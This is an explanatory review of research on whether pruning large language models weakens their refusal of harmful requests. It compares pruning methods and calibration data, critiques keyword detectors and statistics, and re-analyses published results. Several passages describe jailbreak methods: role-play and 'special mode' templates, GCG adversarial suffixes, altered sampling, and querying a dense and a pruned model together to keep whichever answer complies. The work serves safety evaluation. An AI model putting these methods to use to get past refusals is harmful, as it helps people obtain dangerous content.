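# How pruning affects the safety alignment of language models

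## How language models are pruned and how their safety is measured

Pruning compresses a trained neural network by deleting some of its parameters, usually by setting them to zero. Engineers prune large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they are expensive to store and run. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) reports that a model with 175 billion parameters takes up at least 320 gigabytes, enough to fill five data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). The original model is called the dense model, and the pruned model's sparsity is the share of its weights set to zero.

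Most studies of pruning test whether the pruned model still predicts text and answers questions about as well as the dense one. Fewer test whether it still refuses harmful requests, as its developers trained it to do, and their results conflict. In some experiments light pruning makes a model harder to trick into complying, while in others pruning makes it less likely to refuse.

### What pruning deletes

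A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long list of numbers for each. A stack of layers revises these lists. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's list separately. Both blocks work mainly by multiplying the lists by large matrices, whose entries are the weights. Each row of a matrix holds all the weights used to compute one output number. These matrices hold around 99% of the parameters in LLaMA, Meta's family of openly available models, according to *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Pruning methods generally target only these matrices.

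Unstructured pruning deletes the individual weights that score lowest on some measure of importance, wherever they occur. Semi-structured pruning deletes a fixed number of weights from every small block, most often two of every four consecutive weights (the 2:4 pattern). Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads, channels or layers, so the matrices shrink.

At a given sparsity, pruning does less damage when there are fewer restrictions on which weights can be removed. The usual measure of damage is perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts held-out text. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B (7 billion parameters), perplexity rose from 5.68 to 7.26 with unstructured pruning and to 11.53 with the 2:4 pattern.

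Unstructured pruning by itself saves little storage or time. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) measured file size and speed on Apple hardware. Google's Gemma-2-9b took up 18.52 gigabytes both before and after pruning, and needed about 0.455 seconds per test item at every sparsity up to 70%. A stored zero takes up as many bits as any other number, and ordinary matrix routines still multiply by it. A format that skips the zeros has to record the positions of the remaining weights. In *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that at 50% sparsity these positions can take up as much space as the weights themselves.

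The sparse matrix units on recent Nvidia GPUs accelerate the 2:4 pattern but not looser patterns. Using 2:4 sparsity, Sun and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times on the matrix multiplications of LLaMA-65B and an end-to-end speedup of 1.24 times for LLaMA-7B. For unstructured sparsity near 50%, Lu and colleagues claim that their GPU routine is the first to beat dense multiplication, though it is still slower when the model is reading a long prompt rather than generating text. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) likewise describes official sparse routines that often run slower than dense ones. CPUs and custom chips benefit more readily, according to *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025). Experiments on unstructured pruning therefore show how deleting weights affects refusal, but often in models that few people would yet have a practical reason to deploy.

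### How a method chooses the weights

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values, either within each layer or across the whole network. It needs no data and almost no computation. It worked well on small image models but works badly on large language models. Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning preserved the accuracy of OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, only up to 10% sparsity, and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

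The trouble is that a weight's effect depends on the number it multiplies. In models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few of the internal values grow about 100 times larger than the rest, and a small weight attached to one of them can matter a great deal. Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues, therefore scores each weight by its size times the size of its input:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i. The second factor is the L2 norm of input j, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the tokens of a sample text. Wanda compares scores within each output row. At 50% sparsity, every row loses the lower-scoring half of its weights, so no output loses all its weights.

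Suppose a row has two weights, 0.1 on an input of norm 20 and 1.0 on an input of norm 1, and one must be deleted. Magnitude pruning deletes the first because 0.1 is the smaller number. Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by its input's norm, which gives scores of 0.1 × 20 = 2 and 1.0 × 1 = 1, and deletes the second because removing it changes the output less. If the input norms were equal, both methods would delete the same weight.

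SparseGPT, the method of Frantar and Alistarh, goes a step further. For each layer it looks for a sparse matrix whose outputs on the sample text stay as close as possible to the original outputs, in squared error. As it deletes weights it adjusts others in the same row to make up for the lost contribution. Sun and colleagues compared the three methods on LLaMA-7B, with half the weights removed in the unstructured pattern:

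| Method | Basis of the score | Needs sample text | Changes the surviving weights | Perplexity (dense: 5.68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Size of the weight | No | No | 17.29 |
| Wanda | Size of the weight times input norm | Yes | No | 7.26 |
| SparseGPT | Estimated error in the layer's output | Yes | Yes | 7.22 |

Pruning to the same sparsity damages larger models less. At 50% sparsity with SparseGPT, the perplexity of the smallest OPT model (125 million parameters) rose from 27.66 to 36.85, while that of OPT-175B improved slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21. Damage also grows much faster than sparsity. According to Lu and colleagues, pruning a 7-billion-parameter Llama with Wanda raises its perplexity from 5.47 to 7.79 at 50% sparsity, 15.3 at 60% and 214.9 at 70%. A model with perplexity that high can hardly write connected text, so if it fails to refuse, the failure may have little to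 do with safety in particular.

Which layers the percentage refers to also matters. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) pruned only the attention layers in their main experiment. Attention holds about a third of the weights in each layer of Llama-2 7B, so their "20% sparsity" removes roughly 7% of each layer's weights.

### Calibration data

Wanda and SparseGPT need sample text, called calibration data. As the model processes this text, the pruning method records the activations (the internal values that the text produces) and uses them to select which weights to keep. The sample is usually small, with 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, often from C4, a filtered collection of web pages.

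The choice of calibration sample can affect how well a pruned model performs, although developers of pruning methods had assumed that almost any sample would do. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, drew ten samples from C4 and pruned the same models with each. With SparseGPT, the accuracy of LLaMA-7B on one small test of logical inference ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%, depending only on the sample. With Wanda, the model's average accuracy varied less, by half a point across five sources of text. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024) found a wider spread on Gemma 2B, of 3.2 points for Wanda and 7.5 for SparseGPT. Both studies measured performance on ordinary tasks and did not measure refusal.

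Pruning may damage refusal more than it damages ordinary ability. A weight might matter mainly for dangerous requests, because its input is large on them and close to zero otherwise. Web pages presumably contain few exchanges in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Wanda would therefore compute a small input norm over 128 passages of such text, give the weight a low score, and delete it. The deletion would barely change perplexity on other web text.

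Rath and Maliakkal offer an explanation of this kind for their results on social bias, but they did not test it. A direct test would prune the same model twice, changing only the calibration data. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) ran such a comparison in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. One calibration set contained harmful requests that Llama-2 had refused, and the other contained everyday instructions with safety-related prompts filtered out. The explanation cannot apply to magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration data. If magnitude pruning damages refusal, there must be another cause, perhaps that refusal depends on small weights.

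### Refusal and how experimenters count it

A pretrained language model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, and often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. When the preferred answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, the model learns to refuse. Pruning can disrupt this behavior because the training changes the same weights that produce every other answer, rather than adding a separate filter. In the models that Chhabra and Khalili examined, refusal depends on a single direction in the internal activations, called the refusal direction.

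Models differ in how much of this training they had. Of the three that Hasan and colleagues pruned, Llama-2 Chat went through RLHF for safety, while Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2 were only fine-tuned on example conversations or instructions. If a model rarely refuses requests before pruning, pruning can't lower its refusal rate by much.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share on which a person or program judges that the model complied. A response can be neither a refusal nor compliance, though experimenters often treat the two rates as if they add up to 100%. Hasan and colleagues sorted responses into refused, incomplete (an attempt that was irrelevant, inadequate or wrong) and correct. They counted both incomplete and correct responses as successful attacks, so a damaged model that answers a dangerous question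 with nonsense gets the same safety score as one that answers it well.

A model's measured safety depends heavily on who or what judges its responses. A keyword detector searches each response for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am sorry". Chhabra and Khalili used one, with a list of phrases for each model, and scored every response without such a phrase as a successful attack. Keyword detectors need little compute and always score the same response the same way. However, they count gibberish as compliance and fail to detect compliance that follows an apology.

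A model judge is a second language model that reads the response and classifies it. Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on 150 responses they had labelled by hand, and it agreed with their labels on all 59 held-out examples. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could still be around 5%.

Some studies measure refusal and harmfulness separately. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports both a harmfulness measure and a keyword count of refusals, which also counts merely cautionary language. Across its pruned models, the fall in harmfulness and the rise in refusals had a correlation of 0.656, which is too weak for one measure to replace the other.

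*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) uses a different measure, safety erosion, which counts the harmful prompts that the dense model refused and the compressed model did not. This catches losses that an average would hide, but it does not count new refusals, so it can never show that pruning improved safety. For example, a pruned model that lost ten refusals and gained ten others would have the same refusal rate as before but would still show erosion.

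Models can also over-refuse, which means declining harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate and be useless. If pruning raises the refusal rate, the model may have become better at recognising harm, or it may just refuse more often. Distinguishing the two requires testing the model on harmless requests, ideally ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning can't replace this testing, since they seldom give a model any reason to refuse.

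### Plain requests and jailbreaks

The simplest test gives the model a harmful request in plain words. Many experiments use requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. Plain requests show whether the model still refuses after pruning. A well-trained dense model already refuses nearly all of them, so pruning can lower the refusal rate a lot but can hardly raise it.

A jailbreak is a prompt written or optimised to get past safety training. Handwritten jailbreaks are usually templates with a slot for the request. Hasan and colleagues used ten: four role-play templates, which ask the model to speak as a character without scruples; three that shift attention by placing the request inside another task; and three that claim a special mode or authority in which the rules no longer apply. They put 225 harmful tasks into each template, which gave 2,250 prompts. Unlike plain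 requests, templates test whether the model still recognises a harmful request when it is presented under a pretext.

The best-known method for generating optimised suffixes is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). It appends a string of tokens to the request, uses the model's gradients to find token swaps that make a compliant answer more likely, keeps the best swap and repeats, often for hundreds of steps. The finished suffix tends to look like gibberish. Because the search follows one model's gradients, a suffix that worked on the dense model may fail on the pruned one merely because the weights have changed. It therefore matters whether experimenters rerun the search on the pruned model, as an attacker with access to its weights could. Hasan and colleagues ran new searches, but for only ten requests per model. To save computation, Chhabra and Khalili prepared several suffixes in advance and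 used the three that worked best. They also tried decoding attacks, which leave the request unchanged but alter how words are sampled from the model.

### The question

Studies conflict on whether light pruning makes models refuse more harmful requests or fewer. Hasan and colleagues pruned Llama-2 Chat 7B with Wanda and found that it refused more jailbreak prompts than the dense model at 20% sparsity, but fewer at 30%. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* reports that the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct showed safety erosion of 9% at 10% sparsity and 14% at 20%, levels at which Llama-2 had seemed to benefit. But the experiments differ in more than the size and generation of their models. Hasan and colleagues used role-play and similar templates and counted all refusals, while the second study used plain requests and counted only lost refusals. The second study also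 attributes its losses to magnitude-based pruning, not Wanda.

The direction of the effect may depend on the sparsity, the pruning method, the model or the measure of safety. Two such studies differ in nearly all of these, so comparing them cannot show which ones matter. Comparisons within a single study are more informative, and one from Chhabra and Khalili suggests that the measure matters. After they removed half the weights of Llama-2 with Wanda, calibrated on everyday instructions, the attack success rate rose from 16% to 17% on plain requests and from 9% to 24% on requests with adversarial suffixes.

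## Light magnitude pruning of six newer models

Hasan and colleagues found extra refusals at 20% sparsity using one pruning method, Wanda, on models released in 2023. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues tested magnitude pruning over the same light range of sparsity on six models from 2024. At 10% sparsity, no model refused fewer requests overall than its dense version. At 20%, three models refused slightly more and three slightly fewer. For pruning, these results don't support the paper's conclusion that compression "systematically degrades guardrails".

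### The experiment

The models are Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Gemma-2-2B from Google, Phi-3.5-mini from Microsoft (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen-2.5-7B from Alibaba and Mistral-7B v0.3 from Mistral. Li and colleagues ranked the weights of all the attention and MLP matrices together by absolute size and set the smallest 10% or 20% to zero. Because the ranking covers the whole network, a layer whose weights are small throughout can lose far more than 20% of them.

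Hasan and colleagues pruned only the attention layers, so their 20% setting, at which Llama-2 refused more, removed a smaller share of the model than even the 10% setting here.

Each model then answered 100 harmful requests, taken from a public collection and presented without any jailbreak. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and stopped each answer after 64 tokens, or about 50 words. A keyword detector sorted the answers into refusals and everything else.

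The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the pruned model's outcome differs from the dense model's, in either direction. Safety erosion counts only the lost refusals, so the remaining flips are prompts that only the pruned model refused:

refusals gained = flip rate − safety erosion

net change = refusals gained − refusals lost

Llama-3.2-1B at 10% sparsity had a flip rate of 20% and an erosion of 9%. It lost 9 refusals and gained 11, a net change of +2. In the table below, the flips and lost refusals are published figures. The gained refusals and net changes are calculated from them and do not appear in the paper.

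| Model | Flips at 10% | Lost | Gained | Net | Flips at 20% | Lost | Gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20 | 9 | 11 | +2 | 24 | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0 | 3 | +3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 22 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 1 | 3 | +2 | 11 | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 7 | 5 | −2 |

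The subtraction assumes that both rates are percentages of all 100 prompts. The paper's wording would also allow erosion to be a percentage of only the prompts that the dense model refused. But every erosion value is a whole number, even though the paper prints two decimals, and percentages of 100 prompts have to be whole numbers. Under the other reading, if a dense model refused 88 prompts and its pruned version lost 12 of those refusals, erosion would be 13.64%. If the assumption is wrong, the subtraction makes the pruned models look worse than they are, because it overcounts lost refusals and undercounts gained ones.

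### Losses and gains together

Across the six models, pruning at 10% sparsity removed 28 refusals and added 35, out of 600 answers. At 20%, it removed 44 and added 40. Erosion leaves out the added refusals, so it doesn't show the net change. The added refusals aren't necessarily improvements, since Li and colleagues didn't test harmless requests, which would have revealed any over-refusal.

Li and colleagues also conclude that models below 4 billion parameters are more fragile. At 20% sparsity, the small models changed their answers on 17 of 100 prompts on average, compared with 11 for the larger ones, although Gemma-2-2B was the most stable of all six models. The three small models together lost 26 refusals and gained 26, so they refused as often as before pruning, while the three larger ones lost 18 and gained 14.

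The change from the lower sparsity to the higher one is better evidence of harm. Lost refusals rose in five of the six models and fell in none, and their total grew by 16, while gained refusals grew by only 5. One would expect this if damage to refusal begins somewhere around 20% sparsity and grows from there. But the numbers are small, and two sparsity levels are too few to tell whether the trend continues.

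### Whether chance could explain the changes

The dense and pruned models answer the same 100 prompts, so comparing their refusal rates as if they came from separate samples wastes information. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends McNemar's test, a paired test from 1947, for comparing a compressed model with its original. Applied to refusals, the test uses only the flipped prompts, which one model refuses and the other doesn't, because the rest can't show which model refuses more. If pruning has no tendency in either direction, each flip is as likely to be a lost refusal as a gained one, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the flips did.

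Qwen-2.5-7B at 20% sparsity has the largest net loss, with 7 refusals lost and 2 gained. If pruning had no tendency either way, each of these nine changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. Nine tosses have 2⁹ = 512 possible outcomes. Of these, 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 have two gains or fewer, and another 46 have two losses or fewer. The p-value is 92/512, or about 0.18, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in nearly one experiment in five. This is the smallest p-value among the twelve comparisons. Llama-3.2-1B at 20%, with 14 lost and 10 gained, has a p-value of 0.54. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test for deterioration, which would halve the value for Qwen to 0.09.

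They also describe a pooled test, which adds up the flips from several comparisons. For the six models at 20% sparsity, 44 losses against 40 gains give a p-value of about 0.74. The p-value is only a rough guide because all six models answered the same prompts, so their flips may not be independent.

None of this proves that light pruning leaves refusal alone. With four flips, even four losses and no gains would give a p-value of 0.125, so for three of the six models at 10% sparsity no possible split of the flips could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Llama-3.2-1B, with its 20 flips, would have needed at least 15 losses, a net drop of 10 points. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, works out how many test items it takes to show that a compressed model stays within a margin m of the original:

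n = p_d · ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²

Here p_d is the share of items on which the two models disagree. The two constants set the risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent at 5% and the chance of confirming a true equivalence at 80%. If p_d is 20% and the margin is 5 percentage points, the formula gives about 500 prompts. A hundred prompts are too few to show whether the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B dropped or stayed about the same.

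### Flips without any pruning

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed counting flips in compressed large language models, because models with nearly unchanged accuracy often answered individual questions differently. But answers also change without compression. Computers round long sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between runs, programs and machines. Kübler and colleagues reran an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary benchmarks, and 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Different hardware or software settings raised the share to as much as 2.8%.

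Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the same thing for refusals. He gave unmodified models 876 harmful prompts five times each, with greedy decoding. The verdict changed at least once on 5.1% of the prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and on 9.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B. After pruning, verdicts flipped on 4% of prompts for both models at 10% sparsity, and on 11% for Llama and 9% for Qwen at 20%. Comparing these figures somewhat understates the effect of pruning, because Larsen had five runs in which a verdict could change, sorted answers into three classes instead of two, and used a model judge that was sometimes inconsistent. Still, some of the flips in the larger models could well have occurred if Li and colleagues had run the dense model twice, and they report no such rerun.

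Rerunning is less likely to explain the 20% for Llama-3.2-1B. This model seems easily disturbed by any change, since storing its weights with 8 bits each, usually a mild form of compression, flipped 12% of its outcomes. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), the number of decisions that change depends on how many were already close to the boundary between refusing and complying. If many were close, a small change to the model will flip some in each direction.

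Li and colleagues tried to measure indecision using the entropy of the model's first token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many openings. They expected entropy to rise as refusals became less certain, but at 20% sparsity it fell in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, the two models with the most flips, and rose in Gemma-2-2B, the model with the fewest. One reason may be that a model can split its probability between two openings that both lead to a refusal, which raises entropy without making the refusal less certain.

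### Why lost refusals matter when the total holds

A model can become more dangerous while its refusal rate stays the same, for example if it starts explaining how to make a poison and starts refusing to write insulting poems. The new refusals would offset the lost ones only if the requests were of similar severity. Li and colleagues do not report which prompts the six models started or stopped refusing, so it is unknown whether anything like this happened to them.

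Someone who can run both versions of a model can also put every request to each and keep whichever answer complies. With Llama-3.2-1B at 10% sparsity, that person gets past nine refusals of the dense model. The eleven refusals that the pruned model gained are no obstacle, since the dense model doesn't refuse those requests. (Sampling several answers from a single model can have a similar effect, so pruning isn't the only way to get there.)

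Because of these flips, developers can't assume that a pruned model will respond to each request as the dense model did in safety tests. The same is true of ordinary abilities. Singh found 145 published comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had identical accuracy, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. Safety erosion is a sensible measure of how much a developer would have to recheck after pruning, but it is misleading as evidence that pruned models refuse less.

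### The keyword detector

All these counts come from a detector that labels an answer a refusal if it contains any of nine words and phrases. Some are stock openings such as "I cannot" and "sorry", but four are the single words "illegal", "dangerous", "unethical" and "harmful". An answer that begins by warning that picking locks can be illegal and then explains how to do it therefore counts as a refusal. If the pruned model gives the same instructions without the warning, the detector records a lost refusal, although both models complied. It records a gained refusal when pruning adds such a warning.

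*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check of 67 responses that a phrase filter had flagged as refusals, of which 63 were refusals. The four mistakes were substantive answers with the phrase in the middle. All 54 responses that opened with a refusal phrase were refusals. Li and colleagues' detector accepts its keywords anywhere in the answer, and a word like "dangerous" is far more likely than "I cannot" to appear in a helpful answer.

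The detector can also miss refusals, because its list contains "I am unable" but not "I'm unable" or "I won't". Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, found that their phrase matcher missed refusals because Llama-3.2 writes a curly apostrophe where their list had a straight one. Li and colleagues do not say how they treated apostrophes. If their detector had the same fault, it would count a refusal as lost whenever the pruned Llama-3.2-1B, the model with the highest erosion at 20% sparsity, switched from "I cannot help" to "I can't help".

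Phrase matchers with more careful lists agree with human readers about 90% of the time. Dhoka and colleagues measured 92% after their correction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 90.0% for phrase matching and 96.3% for WildGuard, a language model trained to classify refusals. If a detector misjudged 10% of answers, and its mistakes on the dense and pruned models were unrelated, it would report flips on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of prompts even if pruning had not changed the model's behaviour. Real mistakes are related, because the two models usually give similar answers, so the rate of false flips should be well below 18%. But most of the flip rates in the table are also below 18%, so this estimate does not rule out detector mistakes as their cause.

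Refusals come early, so most should still be detectable within the 64-token limit. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5 began with the same few words of apology. The limit also removes closing warnings that the detector would have mistaken for refusals. However, 64 tokens is only about 50 words, which is seldom enough to tell whether a compliant answer contains anything useful to the person asking, so a lost refusal does not by itself show that the answer was harmful.

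### Harmful answers from the same models

Li and colleagues cite *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that pruning weakens refusal. That paper is mainly about models that an attacker has tampered with before anyone prunes them, but it also includes results for untampered models. Egashira and colleagues gave each model 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, score the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, with 4 and 5 counting as harmful. When they removed the smallest 20% of the weights in each layer of five untampered models, the share of harmful answers changed very little, by between −0.3 and +1.7 percentage points. When they used Wanda to remove half the weights, the share rose in all five.

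Two of the five models also appear in Li and colleagues' experiment. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.7% to 8.0% for Qwen-2.5-7B, or one more in 300, and from 7.3% to 9.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, or five more. So although Qwen's net loss of five refusals was the worst result in the table above, its harmful answers did not clearly rise in a test three times the size. Egashira and colleagues set a separate threshold for each layer, so the two experiments are not exact copies, and they report only totals, in which flips in opposite directions could cancel out. But they judged what the answers contained, which makes their result the stronger evidence on whether light magnitude pruning makes these two models more harmful.

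### No jailbreak templates

Both experiments used direct requests, whereas Hasan and colleagues found their increase in refusals on role-play and similar templates. Chhabra and Khalili's heavily pruned Llama-2 was almost unchanged on direct requests but much weaker against adversarial suffixes, and tests with direct requests could similarly miss an increase in refusals on templated prompts. Direct requests also leave less room for improvement, though there was some here. By the detector's count, Phi-3.5-mini refused 12 more of the 100 prompts at 20% sparsity, so its dense version must have failed to refuse at least 12.

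The results for magnitude pruning therefore neither contradict nor support the increase that Hasan and colleagues measured with Wanda. Finding out whether the method, the models or the prompts account for the difference would require pruning these six models with both methods and testing them on both the templates and the plain requests.

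## Refusal in Llama-2 and Llama-3 after half the weights are removed

Chance could explain most of the changes in refusal at 20% sparsity, but some of the changes at 50% are too large for that. Chhabra and Khalili removed half the weights of two Llama models and examined the internal activations behind refusal. They found that a single direction still controls refusal after pruning, but that it has shifted, and they attribute the models' loss of safety to this shift. Their own numbers fit that explanation poorly. The experiment gives better evidence that the choice of calibration data matters, since models calibrated on examples of refusals resisted attacks better than models calibrated on ordinary instructions.

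### The experiment

Chhabra and Khalili pruned Llama-2 Chat 7B and Llama-3 Instruct 8B, both of which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They pruned all the attention and MLP matrices to 50% unstructured sparsity, one layer at a time, and recomputed each layer's output before moving to the next.

Chhabra and Khalili used magnitude pruning once and Wanda twice, with a different calibration set each time. Earlier researchers had built the first set, Align, from the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. They set aside 100 instructions for testing, gave the other 420 to Llama-2 Chat, and kept those it refused, together with its refusals. The second set, Alpaca, consists of everyday instructions and answers, with the safety-related ones removed. Because Align contains Llama-2's refusals, Llama-3 was calibrated on another model's responses. Magnitude pruning damaged Llama-3 so badly that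 Chhabra and Khalili left that version out of their results.

Each version then answered the 100 test requests under several conditions. The table gives the attack success rates in percent. For the last two columns, the experimenters changed how the model samples words and drew five answers per request.

| Model | Version | Plain request | Adversarial suffix | Altered sampling, chat format | Altered sampling, no chat format |
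|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Dense | 16 | 9 | 0.6 | 27.0 |
| Llama-2 | Wanda, Align | 17 | 13 | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama-2 | Wanda, Alpaca | 17 | 24 | 2.2 | 31.6 |
| Llama-2 | Magnitude | 60 | 35 | 1.0 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3 | Dense | 1 | 1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3 | Wanda, Align | 1 | 4 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3 | Wanda, Alpaca | 4 | 13 | 11.2 | 12.0 |

### The missing chat format

Oddly, the dense Llama-2 complied with more plain requests than requests with an adversarial suffix. This is probably because Chhabra and Khalili used the chat format, which marks where the user's message begins and ends, in the suffix test but not for plain requests. Llama-2's chat training used these markers, so without them the model may continue the text of a request instead of answering it.

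Magnitude pruning raised Llama-2's attack success rate on plain requests from 16% to 60%, but only when the prompts omitted the chat format. With the format, and with altered sampling that should make refusal harder, the pruned model complied in 1% of its answers, compared with 0.6% for the unpruned model. Someone using the pruned model through an ordinary chat program would probably have seen it refuse nearly every plain request.

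The suffix results are more worrying because the rates rose even with the chat format present. Chhabra and Khalili optimised the suffixes on the dense models, but the suffixes worked better on the pruned ones. An attacker who optimised new suffixes on the pruned model might succeed even more often.

### Which increases exceed chance

Chhabra and Khalili published only totals, not the outcome for each request, but the totals are enough to put an upper limit on the p-value. They used three suffixes and don't explain how they combined the results, so this calculation assumes that each of the 100 requests counts once in the suffix test. The unpruned Llama-2 complied with 9 requests, and the pruned version calibrated on Alpaca complied with 24. The p-value is highest if the two versions never complied with the same request, which would mean that pruning added 24 successes and removed 9. Even then,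 McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.014. For Llama-3, which went from 1 success to 13, the p-value is at most 0.002.

With Align, Llama-2 went from 9 successful attacks to 13. If the original 9 all still succeeded, the p-value would be 0.125, and otherwise it would be higher. Llama-3's rise from 1 to 4 is no stronger evidence of an effect. So the experiment shows that pruning with ordinary calibration data weakened both models against suffixes, but not whether pruning with Align did.

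### Broken answers

The keyword detector, which used a list of 15 words and phrases, also counted incoherent answers as successful attacks. This matters most for magnitude pruning, which damaged the model's general ability. Llama-2's average accuracy on five standard tests was about 54% after magnitude pruning and 60% to 61% after Wanda. On one of these tests, where each question has two possible answers, the magnitude-pruned model scored 54%, little better than guessing.

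Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, counted incoherent answers separately. They pruned LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images, with Wanda. A model judge then sorted its answers to 420 harmful inputs:

| Sparsity | Coherent refusal | Coherent compliance | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0.0% |
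| 10% | 37.0% | 61.6% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 62.3% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 64.4% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 22.0% |

If every answer other than a refusal counted as a successful attack, the success rate would rise from 61% in the dense model to 78% at 50% sparsity, but coherent compliance fell from 61% to 56%. The pruned model refused less and was also less able to give a harmful answer. A similar effect may explain part of the 60% for magnitude-pruned Llama-2. It is less likely to explain the results for the Wanda versions, which kept more of their ability and whose failures on plain requests hardly increased.

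LLaVA's refusals declined slightly at each pruning step from 10% to 30%. *Compressed but Compromised?*, a NeurIPS 2025 study, however, reports that pruning by 10% to 30% made models more resistant to jailbreaks, while heavier compression made them less resistant. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the LLaVA inputs were mostly direct requests in text or images rather than jailbreaks. Chhabra and Khalili tested only 50% sparsity, so their experiment can't show at what sparsity the damage to Llama begins.

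### Calibration on refusals

The two Wanda versions of each model differ only in their calibration data, which is either Align or Alpaca. Across the eight comparisons in the first table, Align gave the lower attack success rate seven times and tied once. The gaps are largest in the suffix test, where the rate was 13% with Align and 24% with Alpaca for Llama-2, and 4% and 13% for Llama-3. Depending on how much the successful attacks on the two versions overlap, the p-value for this gap is between 0.001 and 0.10 for Llama-2 and between 0.004 and 0.049 for Llama-3.

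This supports the idea that ordinary calibration text leads Wanda to delete weights needed for refusal. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) points out that calibration data affects only which weights Wanda deletes. Align must therefore have helped by raising the scores of weights that are active when a model reads a harmful request or writes a refusal, so that Wanda deleted others, and not by teaching the models anything new about refusing. Calibration on refusals might have a larger effect with SparseGPT, which also adjusts the surviving weights, but Chhabra and Khalili didn't try it.

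The benefit could not be assumed, because *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) reports that calibrating on data from a particular task does not necessarily make the pruned model better at that task than calibrating on general text does. Average accuracy on the five standard tests was only slightly lower with Align than with Alpaca for Llama-2 (59.5% versus 61.2%), and nearly equal for Llama-3.

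The comparison is limited because the Align examples and the test requests both come from AdvBench. No request appears in both sets, but AdvBench requests are all short commands in much the same style. Align may therefore have protected refusal of AdvBench-like requests and done little for other kinds of harmful requests. Testing the same pruned models on a second collection would show whether this is the case. Alpaca, the other dataset in the comparison, is also an extreme choice because it lacks even the few safety-related examples that a general sample might include.

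The number of calibration examples and the particular ones drawn can also matter. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) reports that safety after pruning Qwen2-VL-7B, another model that reads images, improved as the calibration set grew from 2 to about 64 examples, then declined as it grew to 512. Williams and Aletras had already found that accuracy on ordinary tasks can depend on which examples are drawn. Chhabra and Khalili report one result for each calibration set, so some of the gap between Align and Alpaca could be due to which examples were drawn.

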